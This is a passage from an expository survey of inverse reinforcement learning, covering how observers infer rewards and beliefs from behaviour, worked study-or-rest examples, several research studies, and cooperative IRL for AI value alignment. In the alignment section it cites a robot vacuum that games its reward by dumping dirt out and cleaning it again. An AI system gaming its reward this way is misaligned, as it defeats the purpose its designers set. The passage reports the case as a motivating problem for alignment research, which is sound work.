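Potential shaping explains why a small mistake about γ can matter so much. An observer who thinks γ is 0.89 can't distinguish a reward from versions of it shaped with 0.89. If the true γ is 0.90, the shaping no longer cancels completely, and a potential of 1,000 for some state leaves a spurious penalty of 10 for reaching it. The penalty grows in proportion to the potential, which has no upper limit.

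This is a worst case, and extra knowledge can make the actual error small. In the study-or-rest example, an observer who knows the rewards for studying and resting and assumes a γ of 0.89 infers a reward of 0.52 for music instead of 0.50. Skalse and Abate also find that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of the problem. If rewards depend only on the state and action, for example, the observer can no longer shift reward between the possible outcomes of an action. But the restriction has to be true of the person, and even then it doesn't guarantee that the inference will be robust to errors in the transition probabilities.

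They also prove that, under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, two almost identical policies can come from opposite rewards. An observer could therefore confuse the two rewards, because any finite sample will contain small errors in the observed policy. In the course that teaches nothing, a student who very slightly prefers studying might study on 50.1% of evenings, and one who very slightly prefers resting on 49.9%. Their distance measure ignores the size of preferences, so it treats confusing these students as the largest possible error, though the mistake would hardly matter to an observer who wants to help the student. More worryingly, the result still holds if the observer considers only rewards of a fixed overall size, because potential shaping can bring a reward with weak preferences up to that size without affecting behaviour.

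### When a bias makes wants easier to see

A known bias can help an observer infer what a person values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a traveller near a hole, with a reward of 1 in one direction and 4 in the other. A rational traveller moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

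The same can happen with a textbook that works only one time in ten. A perfect planner with the usual dislike of studying would study only if an evening of music were worth more than 1.11, and so would rest whether the music was worth 0.05 or 0.5. An optimist who always expects the book to work would rest if it was worth 0.05 and study if it was worth 0.5. An observer who knew about the optimism could tell which of the two values was right, but one who didn't would see the optimist studying and conclude that music was worth more than 1.11, which is more than twice its true value of 0.5.

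Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues also tested many models of bias from psychology. Using the wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, under which a tiny mismatch can do as much damage as a large one.

### Options the person never considered

An observer also has to decide which options a person was choosing between. Suppose skilled people have never heard of the organ and all play the piano. If they play the organ on fewer than one evening in a thousand, an observer who assumes these people know about both instruments will infer that the organ is at least 6.9 units worse for them than the piano, mistaking their ignorance of the organ for a strong dislike of it.

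The mistake can also distort other estimates. A person who expects to have only the piano will study on 36% of evenings, because becoming skilled offers less choice. An observer who sees only unskilled people, and assumes they expect to have both instruments, will infer a reward of −0.19 for an evening of music, even though these people like music as much as the original student does.

Rachel Freedman and colleagues studied this kind of error in 2020 and, according to Skalse and Abate, showed that a wrong assumption about the available options is catastrophic in some cases. More data from the same people won't reveal the error, since people who don't know about an option never choose it. The observer would have to ask them, or tell them about the organ and see what they do.

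### Planning in a simplified picture

People may also know about an option but leave it out of their construal, the simplified picture of a task that they use to decide what to do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a pedestrian standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian is thinking about the lane might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

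In this account, the person plans with a construal, which replaces the true transition probabilities with simplified ones. The observer uses Bayesian IRL to infer the reward and the construal together.

Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring construals. The bound is the largest reward multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)² and by the greatest mismatch between the real and simplified transition probabilities. With a γ of 0.9, γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, so a small mismatch could allow a large loss. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, however, no two policies can differ in value by more than 20, so the bound gives no information once the mismatch exceeds about 0.22, on a scale that goes up to 2.

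They tested the approach on three small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some walls had pale notches that a traveller could walk through. One simulated traveller preferred pink but treated every notch as solid wall. In one maze, it could reach pink by an ordinary path and did so. In the other two, pink seemed out of reach, so it went to yellow. A method that inferred only rewards estimated with high confidence that the traveller preferred yellow. The method that also inferred the construal correctly identified pink as the preferred goal, because the traveller had gone there whenever it looked possible.

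A hundred people then watched the same paths and answered questions about the travellers. In the difficult case, 70% correctly said that the traveller preferred pink, compared with 98 or 99% in the three easier cases. Their average answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the reward-only method, although each correlation rests on only four cases. They had read in the instructions that some travellers might not notice the notches, and that travellers always chose their preferred colour if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a construal to infer a preference when they know what to look for, but it is weaker evidence that they would think of the right construal unprompted.

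An algorithm has the same difficulty. The joint method had to consider only two construals, one with notches and one without. A real street has countless features that a pedestrian might ignore, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a short, hand-written list would not be enough.

### Attention as a cost

Theories of rational inattention explain why people do not consider everything when they choose. Finding out which option is better takes effort, so a person looks into a choice only as far as the likely benefit justifies. The observer then has to infer both the reward and how much effort attention requires.

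It is easy to confuse a small difference in value with a high cost of attention. In Matejka and McKay's model of a single choice, the cost of attention acts as the noise scale. If someone chooses the better of two otherwise similar options 64% of the time, it might be better by 0.57 with an attention cost of 1, or by 1.14 with a cost of 2. A cost that is the same for every choice does little damage, for the same reason that a wrong noise scale does little. But people may read a mortgage contract closely and barely glance at a shelf of soup. An observer who assumed equal attention would then underestimate how much they care about soup.

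In 2020, William Hoiles, Vikram Krishnamurthy and Kunal Pattanayak applied this idea to YouTube comments. They sorted viewers into groups and tested whether each group's commenting was consistent with maximising some reward minus a cost of attention. For most groups it was, and the fitted model also predicted commenting well. Passing the test means that at least one combination of reward and attention cost fits the data. Other combinations may fit too, so the results are better evidence that the model can predict commenting than that it identifies what the viewers wanted.

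### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. A film fan may try several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers, and an observer who treats every early choice as informed will get a confused idea of what the fan likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about such a person by watching their choices but not the rewards they receive.

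They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may learn in any way, as long as their average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. A softmax learner chooses noisily according to their current estimates of how good each action is, and those estimates approach the truth. The table gives the results for an observer whose average error should also shrink towards zero.

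| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| An action that is about as good as the best | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The probabilities of a fully trained softmax chooser | Impossible | Conjectured |
| How good every action is | Impossible | Guaranteed |

To get the guarantee for no-regret learners, the observer only has to guess at each step that the learner's latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most the learner's total loss plus 1. For example, if the learner loses 100 units over 10,000 steps, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per step. When there are several states, the observer remembers the latest action in each, and the bound is the learner's total loss plus the number of states.

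The impossibility proof is just as short. Someone who plays the piano every evening from the start has no regret if the piano is the only instrument they enjoy, and none if they enjoy every instrument equally. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so any estimate of how much they like the organ must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

Softmax learners reveal more because they keep choosing inferior actions now and then. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and takes the logarithms of those counts, as in Hotz and Miller's method. Early choices distort the counts, but later ones gradually outweigh them. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of the number of steps, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error still approaches zero.

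This guarantee weakens as the least common action becomes rarer, because the bound on the error grows. It also requires the observer to know the learner's noise scale and to fix the average value of the actions in each state. When actions have later consequences, the observer recovers the relative long-term values of the actions in each state and still has to separate the rewards from them. In a problem with only one state, accurate estimates of every reward also limit the loss from choosing the wrong action, so the conjecture for that case would mainly add a bound that doesn't weaken when actions are rare.

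All these guarantees depend on the learner eventually learning to choose well. A film fan gets quick feedback and can try again the next evening, but someone choosing a career or a pension gets few attempts and slow feedback. Better choices may therefore never outweigh their mistakes in the record, and an observer could still read those mistakes as preferences.

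## Why IRL is used for lasting valuations and not for tracking beliefs

A film fan's taste for thrillers may last for years, while one review can change what the fan expects of tonight's film. Researchers mostly use IRL to estimate lasting preferences like that taste. They mostly use other methods, called belief tracking, to estimate what a person currently thinks is true.

Using IRL for lasting valuations but not for tracking beliefs is a modelling convention that the mathematics doesn't require. Both tasks start from observed actions and work backwards through a model of how the person plans. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) even write that theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want, can be thought of as equivalent to IRL. There are good practical reasons for the convention,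 but each has exceptions.

### Pooling choices over time

An observer needs to see many choices to estimate a reward. In the study-or-rest example, even 100 choices left the reward for music uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction. The observer can combine that many choices into one estimate only by assuming that the reward stays the same from one evening to the next.

A belief may not last long enough for this. Suppose a good textbook works three evenings in four and a bad one works one evening in four, and the student starts out thinking that a textbook is equally likely to be good or bad. By Bayes' rule, one failed evening lowers the chance that the book is good to 25%, and a second lowers it to 10%. The student may hold each of these beliefs for only one evening, so the observer has only one choice as evidence of each.

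One choice is usually weak evidence of what someone believes. People who think studying always works study on 64% of evenings, and people who think it works one time in four study on 51%. If an observer considers the two beliefs equally likely and then sees someone study, the probability of the first belief rises only from 50% to 55%.

Some behaviour depends almost entirely on beliefs that change this fast. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a task in which people watched two places for events whose probability kept changing. Their eye movements followed their changing expectations and depended little on what the image looked like. An average belief for the whole session would explain few of those movements.

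However, rewards can also change quickly, as they did for the thirsty mice in the maze, and a person can hold the same false belief for years. An observer can pool choices to estimate a lasting belief just as well as a lasting reward.

### A model with no place for beliefs

In the standard MDP, the person always knows the current state. The transition probabilities describe both how the world works and what the person expects, an assumption economists call rational expectations. The model therefore has no separate belief for an observer to estimate.

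A richer model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), separates the state of the world from the person's belief about it. Part of the state is hidden, and the person gets clues about it from observations. The belief assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, and the person plans by considering how each action will change both the world and the belief. An observer can also apply IRL to this model.

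The extra variable makes planning much harder. The student's unfamiliar textbook has only two hidden states, good or bad, but the student's belief that it is good can be any number from 0 to 1, so the planning problem has infinitely many states instead of two. Researchers usually divide this range into a limited number of steps, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of things the person is unsure about (the curse of dimensionality).

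### How long an answer stays useful

An observer who knows the student's rewards can still use them next year, even if the textbook or the price of lessons has changed. But if the observer works out on Tuesday that the student thinks the library is closed, that information becomes useless as soon as the student walks past and sees the lights on. Hours of computing time can therefore be worthwhile for estimating a reward, whereas an estimate of a passing belief has to arrive before the belief changes.

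But while a belief lasts, knowing it can be more useful than knowing a reward. Someone who sees a friend walking towards a shop that has closed down can help by telling them it has closed. To do that, they have to realise that the friend thinks the shop is open, not just know how much the friend likes it.

### When a belief looks like a preference

An observer who wants to know only the rewards still has to assume something about beliefs. Suppose the original course always works, but students think it works only half the time. They study on 64% of evenings, and the observer knows that studying has a reward of −1 and resting a reward of 0.

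The share of evenings spent resting still gives V(unskilled) = 10.19, because resting has the same result whatever the student thinks of the course. The comparison between studying and resting now includes q, the chance of success that students believe in:

0.571 = −1 + 0.9 × q × (V(skilled) − V(unskilled))

Behaviour therefore fixes only the product of q and the gain from becoming skilled, at 1.745. If q is 1, the gain is 1.745 and the reward for an evening of music is 0.50, as before. If q is one half, the gain must be twice as large, so V(skilled) is 13.68 and the reward for music is 0.1 × 13.68 − 0.693 = 0.67.

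| Chance of success that students believe in | Reward for music | Study rate now | Study rate once they learn that the course always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 64% | 64% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 64% | 69% |
| 25% | 1.02 | 64% | 77% |
| 10% | 2.07 | 64% | 91% |

All four rows fit the original behaviour perfectly, so observing more evenings of the same behaviour won't tell them apart. The students won't correct the mistake themselves either, because they can learn about the course only by studying, and anyone who studies once becomes skilled and has no reason to study again. An observer who assumes rational expectations will choose the first row and, if the students are in fact in the second, will underestimate their liking for music by a quarter. Telling the students the truth about the course and watching what they do would show which row is right, provided they believe what they are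 told.

The same equation can also be solved for the belief q. If the observer knows that an evening of music is worth 0.50 and sees people study on 59% of evenings, q is the only unknown, and it equals one half.

### Tennis servers

Professional tennis is a rare case where the reward is hardly in doubt. A server wants to win the game, so an observer can set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, then infer the server's beliefs from their choices. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues did this in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024) for some of the world's best players, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic.

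A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The best choice depends on how likely each serve is to land in and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does. Anderson and colleagues estimated these probabilities from detailed match records, allowing them to vary with the score and with the directions of the two previous first serves. An unrestricted model would have needed 4,536 parameters for each pair of players, far too many for the data, so they used one with 44.

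They then calculated the best serve at every point of a game and found the players were doing considerably worse than they could. By changing only the direction of his serves, Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. These figures assume the receiver doesn't notice the change and adapt, and Anderson and colleagues don't recommend that players adopt the strategy as it stands. Part of the gain comes from the scoring system, which magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games.

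To find out why the players fell short, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models, in which servers plan for the whole game, the current point or only the current serve. Each model allowed the server's beliefs about the chances of success to differ from the true chances. The whole-game model could explain the serves only if the players were much more pessimistic than their records justified, and the data nearly always rejected it. The current-point model usually fitted best, and under it the players' serves were close to the best possible response to their beliefs. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the players' main problem was wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, not an inability to plan.

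This conclusion depends on the model of planning, since each planning horizon implies different beliefs. Knowing the reward removes one source of ambiguity, but planning errors can still look like false beliefs. The study is also an exception to the usual practice of using IRL's approach for lasting valuations and not for beliefs. The beliefs it estimates are assumptions that a player holds over many matches, so Anderson and colleagues could pool serves just as IRL pools choices to estimate a reward.

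### Tracking a belief step by step

Passing beliefs require a method that updates after every action. In a POMDP, the person's own belief changes in two steps. The person first allows for how the world may have changed since the last action, and then gives more weight to the hidden states that make the latest observation likely. If b is the old belief, a the action and o the observation, the new belief in hidden state s′ is proportional to

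P(o|s′,a) × Σ p(s′|s,a) b(s), summing over the possible previous states s

A textbook doesn't change from one evening to the next, so only the second step matters for the student. A failed evening has a probability of 0.25 with a good book and 0.75 with a bad one. Multiplying each by the old belief of 0.5 gives 0.125 and 0.375, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the 25% and 75% from the earlier example.

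An observer can't see the belief and has to infer it from what the person does. Inverse planning does this with a second application of Bayes' rule:

1. List the possible combinations of a preference and a starting belief, and give each a probability.
2. For each combination, work out what the person would believe now, given what they have been able to see.
3. Solve the planning problem for each combination to find how probable each next action is.
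4. When the person acts, multiply the probability of each combination by the probability it gave to that action, and rescale.
5. Return to step 2.

The best-known test of this method is a food-truck experiment that Chris Baker and colleagues published in 2011. As Gelpí and colleagues describe it, people and a Bayesian model observed someone moving through a place where parts of the scene were out of sight and food trucks were sometimes missing. They then inferred which food the person preferred and whether the person had expected a truck to be there. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) treats this as joint inference of beliefs and desires in a POMDP, and reports that such models accurately reproduce human judgements across several kinds of experiment.

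The model is judged here by how closely its inferences match those of human observers. Baker claims only that we tend to expect others to plan rationally when we explain what they do, not that people always plan this way. A close match therefore shows that the model captures how people interpret behaviour, but not that their interpretation is correct.

Gelpí and colleagues built a similar task in which a person walks between rooms to reach a Chinese, a Mexican or a Japanese restaurant. From the starting room, the person can see only that the Chinese restaurant is open. The person walks on until they see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns round and eats at the Chinese restaurant, although the Mexican one is open too. The natural explanation is that the person likes Japanese food best, Chinese second and Mexican third, and hoped that the Japanese restaurant was open. An observer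 using a standard MDP would assume the person knew from the start that the Japanese restaurant was closed. The observer would then find the detour pointless and might well conclude that the person preferred Chinese food.

Bayesian models of this kind need the possible explanations written out in advance. Gelpí and colleagues had GPT-4o, a large language model, propose 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes. At each step, GPT-4o also estimated how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and the researchers then applied Bayes' rule with an ordinary calculation.

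With the Japanese restaurant closed, this method gave the natural explanation a probability of 48.4%. The same language model gave it 1.2% when Gelpí and colleagues asked for the probabilities directly, and 11.9% when they asked it to carry out all the steps in one response. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that the person liked Chinese food best, which was simply what the person chose in the end. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned away anyway, this method correctly lowered the probability of the natural explanation to 0.3%.

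This is a small test, with one path and ten runs per method. The likelihoods also come from the language model's estimates of how people behave, so a systematic error in those estimates would affect the inferred preferences, as any other wrong behavioural model would.

### Fast enough to keep up

Tracking someone's beliefs requires updating the estimate as the person acts, but most IRL methods solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that this is why most IRL methods need too much computation to run live in complex environments. Their alternative infers goals and plans from each action as it happens, but it does not infer beliefs.

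They assume that the person also plans on the go. The person searches for a plan for a limited time, carries out whatever partial plan looks promising, and plans again when it runs out or when something unexpected happens. The observer then never needs a complete plan for any goal. The observer keeps a collection of "particles", each of which is a guess consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and updates them as follows:

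1. Draw a set of goals at random from those considered possible, with several particles for each.
2. When the person acts, check whether each particle's plan already covers the next step, and extend only the plans that don't.
3. Give more weight to the particles whose plans predicted what the person did.
4. If a few particles have nearly all the weight, replace the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones.

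The estimated probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles that share it. An optional step brings back goals that the observer dropped too early.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with Bayesian IRL, which computed a softmax policy for every possible goal. They also tested a version of Bayesian IRL to which they gave the states the person would visit, so that it could focus its planning on them. Nobody could use that version live, but it shows how well the inference works when planning doesn't limit it. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and the average computing time per step.

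| Task | Possible goals | Number of states | Particle method | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | About 10⁵ | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | About 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | About 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

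In the maze and the server task, ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing because its planner had not found a usable policy. In the tiny taxi world, it was faster and more accurate than the particle method by this stage, although the particle method had been more accurate after the first quarter of the actions (53% against 33%). The version of Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge was more accurate than the particle method late in every task.

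The averages also don't show when the computation happens. In the maze, Bayesian IRL needed 3,326 seconds before the first action and then 0.12 seconds per step, while the particle method needed 3.3 seconds at the start and 0.70 seconds per step. An observer who knows the environment and the possible goals well in advance can do the planning beforehand and then use Bayesian IRL in real time. The speed argument therefore applies to large or unfamiliar environments.

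The particle method's estimates also matched people's judgements more closely. Eight people judged ten paths through the maze, and their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the particle method and 0.51 with Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge. In one path, the traveller picks up a key, goes some way, then turns back for a second key that only the blue gem requires. People and the particle method switched to the blue gem at that point. Bayesian IRL continued to favour the yellow one because the softmax rule treats undoing a previous move as a fairly likely mistake. Eight people is a small sample, but the difference is large and has a clear explanation.

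### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Different rewards or different beliefs can explain the same behavior, so an observer who is sure of neither has to estimate both. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) describe the usual distinction: IRL takes the person's model of the world as known and infers the reward, while inverse optimal control takes the reward as known and infers the model. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Rawat and Rust use "inverse optimal control" for the older engineering tradition of inferring costs, and *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* uses it for a method that estimates a person's effort costs, perceptual uncertainty and mistaken assumptions together from how they follow a moving target.

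Wu and colleagues developed their own method for studying animals that look for food, and tested it on a simulated forager. The forager moves between two boxes where food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box gives an unreliable clue to whether food is inside. The forager gains 1 point of reward for food, and loses 0.3 for opening a box and 0.2 for each step of travel. It plans well but is wrong about how the boxes work. For instance, it thinks food appears in the first box with probability 0.20 at each step and disappears with probability 0.10, when the true figures are 0.15 and 0.05.

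The forager's beliefs change constantly. After opening the first box and taking any food, it knows the box is empty. If we leave the colours aside, it then thinks the chance of food is 20% after one step, 34% after two and 44% after three, while the true chances are 15%, 27% and 37%. But the rates it assumes, which produce these beliefs, never change. An observer can therefore pool thousands of choices to estimate those rates, and then use them to calculate what the forager believed at any moment.

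Wu and colleagues do this by alternating between two calculations. They use their current guess about the rates and costs to work out which beliefs the forager probably held at each step. Then they adjust the rates and costs so that those beliefs and the recorded actions become more probable. They repeat this until the estimates settle. The method recovered both the forager's mistaken assumptions and its costs from 5,000 time steps.

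The method could separate the two because Wu and colleagues already knew the structure of the task, as did the forager, and had only about ten numbers to find. They set the value of food to 1, and they could see everything the forager saw. A wrong rate and a high cost also affect behavior differently in this task, because the rate affects how soon the forager returns to a box it has emptied. In the study-or-rest example, by contrast, the belief and the reward both affect a single quantity, the study rate. The simulated forager also followed the model exactly, which no real animal would do.

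Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate rewards and beliefs in much larger problems and state the difficulty directly. Without some restriction, they write, an observer can't tell a truly high reward from a falsely optimistic view of the world. Their restriction is a prior that people's expectations are fairly accurate. The observer looks for the reward and the expectations that maximise

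the log-probability of the recorded actions + λ × the log-probability that those expectations gave to the recorded outcomes

where a larger λ expresses more confidence that the person understands the environment. Wei and colleagues say that this reduces the ambiguity only to some extent.

In the study-or-rest example, every row of the earlier table explains the students' actions equally well, so the first term is the same for every row and the choice depends only on the second. Since the course always worked, with any λ above 0 the method selects the row in which students expect it to work every time, and it estimates the reward for music as 0.50. If the students are pessimists who think the course works half the time, this estimate is wrong, and more data from the same course won't correct it. The recorded actions can outweigh the prior only when different beliefs predict different actions,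 as they did for the forager.

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to train a program to perform well from a limited set of demonstrations. With a large λ, the program learns to plan for the worst in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, and it outperformed earlier methods on simulated robots. Those results support the method as a way to train robots, but they don't test whether the estimated expectations match what any demonstrator thought.

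### Learning the pattern from many people

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network built to distinguish lasting preferences from more recent beliefs. Its subjects are simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places of six types. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The network receives ten of a pedestrian's past journeys, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It estimates preferences from the past journeys, and beliefs by comparing the past journeys with the recent ones. If someone used to visit a café often and has stopped, this counts as evidence that they think it has closed.

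A user can then change one estimate and see what the network predicts. Changing a pedestrian's preferences shifted the predicted destinations towards places that matched the new preferences. Marking a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs made the network less likely to predict a visit there, although Doering and colleagues describe the overall effect as complex.

Someone who has grown tired of a café would also stop visiting it. That couldn't happen in the simulation because preferences never changed. The network's training data also included what each pedestrian believed, and Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would reveal these beliefs. They keep beliefs fixed during a journey and leave continuous belief updating to later work.

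Other researchers leave out beliefs and preferences. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. In their view, IRL and copying behaviour both need too much data, while inverse planning needs too much computation for each prediction. Their method, ROTE, asks a language model to write short computer programs that would produce the behaviour seen so far, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that predict each new action correctly.

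In one example, a household robot picks up a toy, and ROTE's candidate programs include tidying toys into the bedroom and putting them on chairs in the living room. Once the robot puts the toy on a chair, ROTE gives most of the weight to the second program and predicts that the robot will put more toys on chairs. ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the methods Jha and colleagues compared it with, and in a simple grid world it predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. The programs also work in new environments where the same routine applies. But the program for putting toys on chairs doesn't include why anyone would want them there or how much trouble it would be worth, so an observer who needs to know that still has to infer a reward.

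### Measuring the beliefs separately

The confound would disappear if an observer could measure beliefs without relying on behaviour. People can report what they believe, though not always accurately. With an AI system, researchers can also examine the internal activations from which it computes its actions.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with the language model gpt-oss-20b in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid described to it in text. The researchers trained probes (simple classifiers) to read the model's position and the state of the key and door from its activations, and took the probes' output as the model's beliefs. They estimated its values from its moves, using a one-step version of IRL that assumes softmax choice between the squares it could move to next. The value of a square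 accounts for everything that comes later, so it is closer to a long-term valuation than to a reward.

They then asked whether the model chose the best action given its own beliefs and values. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action under the model's beliefs, minus the expected value of the action it took. Suppose the model assigns an 80% chance to being in a square where only going up is worth 1, and a 20% chance to being in one where only going left is worth 1. Going up has an expected value of 0.8 and going left 0.2, so if the model goes left, the gap is 0.6.

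Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues made the model act at once, and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The probes became less accurate after the reasoning, so clearer beliefs don't explain the improvement. On states not seen in training, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% after it. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

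The estimated values are the weakest part of the measurement. They predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time. A gap based on such rough values may partly reflect errors in the values rather than a failure to act on beliefs. Okcu and colleagues also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may partly reflect a change in their scale.

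## Using inferred rewards to tell AI systems what people value

Stuart Russell, who named inverse reinforcement learning, later made it part of a proposal for building safe machines. Engineers usually write down an objective and build a machine to pursue it, but this goes wrong if they write down the wrong objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

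In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell suggests three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The study-or-rest example shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a machine could make an unskilled student skilled overnight. The student's record fits both the original reward function, under which the change is worth 1.74, and the rival one, under which the student loves the course and the change does 3.26 of harm. The machine gives the original a probability of 70%. If it acts on its best guess, its expected gain is 0.7 × 1.74 − 0.3 × 3.26 = 0.24. If it asks first and obeys the answer, its expected gain is 0.7 × 1.74 = 1.22. Asking is still better as long as the student answers wrongly less than about 45% of the time. A machine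 that was certain of the original reward function would expect to gain nothing by asking.

### Learning as a game between two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why ordinary IRL doesn't quite fit this proposal. A robot that adopted a person's reward function as its own would try to get itself coffee in the morning, instead of getting coffee for the person. IRL also assumes that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them. But a person who explains the steps of making coffee and shows the robot where to find the spare coffee teaches it much more than one who just makes coffee efficiently.

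Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats learning what a person values as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows the reward function, while the robot has only a probability for each possible one. At each step, both players see the state of the world, choose an action, and receive the same reward, which is calculated from the human's reward function. This shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the rules don't directly reward teaching or learning.

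In one example, the two players, a human and a robot, make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

1. If the human ignores the robot, the best choice is two staples, worth 1.02, compared with 1 for one item of each kind.
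2. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. If it began by considering every θ equally likely, it now acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to the human.
3. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The human gives up 0.02 of reward and gains 4.1. The same choice benefits the human whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so an expert's normal behaviour isn't always the best way to teach a robot that uses IRL. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to violate the assumption that they simply maximise their own reward.

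Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a simulated grid with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, using a robot that learned by maximum entropy IRL. A simulated expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a simulated teacher visited several good areas to show the robot where they were. The robot learned more from the teacher and performed better afterwards. Teaching worked best when the robot was set up to assume moderately noisy behaviour. It learned nothing if it assumed pure randomness, and assuming perfection left it unable to tell apart the many rewards that predicted the same route.

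Finding the best strategies means solving a POMDP whose hidden state includes the reward function, which takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. A more basic problem is that the best pair of strategies requires each player to know in advance how the other will interpret their actions. Engineers can program the robot to follow such a strategy, but they can't program the human. The game also assumes that the human already knows the reward function and that it stays fixed, whereas Alice's and Bob's preferences change.

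### One task or everything a person values

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes narrow from ambitious value learning. A narrow system learns what someone is trying to do at the moment, such as fix a bug without causing new ones, and helps with that. An ambitious system learns what the person wants in the very long run and chooses how to bring it about. Google Maps is a narrow system because it infers how drivers trade time against comfort but does not assess whether they should make the trip.

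An ambitious system would need to know how people value things they have never had a chance to choose. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. Most people have never had to remove a scorpion from their bedroom, so their behaviour gives no direct evidence that they would mind one. Yet anyone can guess that a stranger would mind, because a scorpion threatens things nearly everyone values, such as health.

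De Font-Reaulx argues that a machine could make the same kind of inference, because people value many things as means to others. The value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the value of the changes it makes to the chances of other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose Miriam accepts an unpleasant flu vaccination with a reward of −0.3, and believes it will cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. If she chose sensibly, avoiding flu must be worth at least 0.3/0.06 = 5 to her. An observer can then predict that she would accept another precaution with a reward of −0.1 that cuts the risk by three percentage points, because that reduction is worth at least 0.15 to her.

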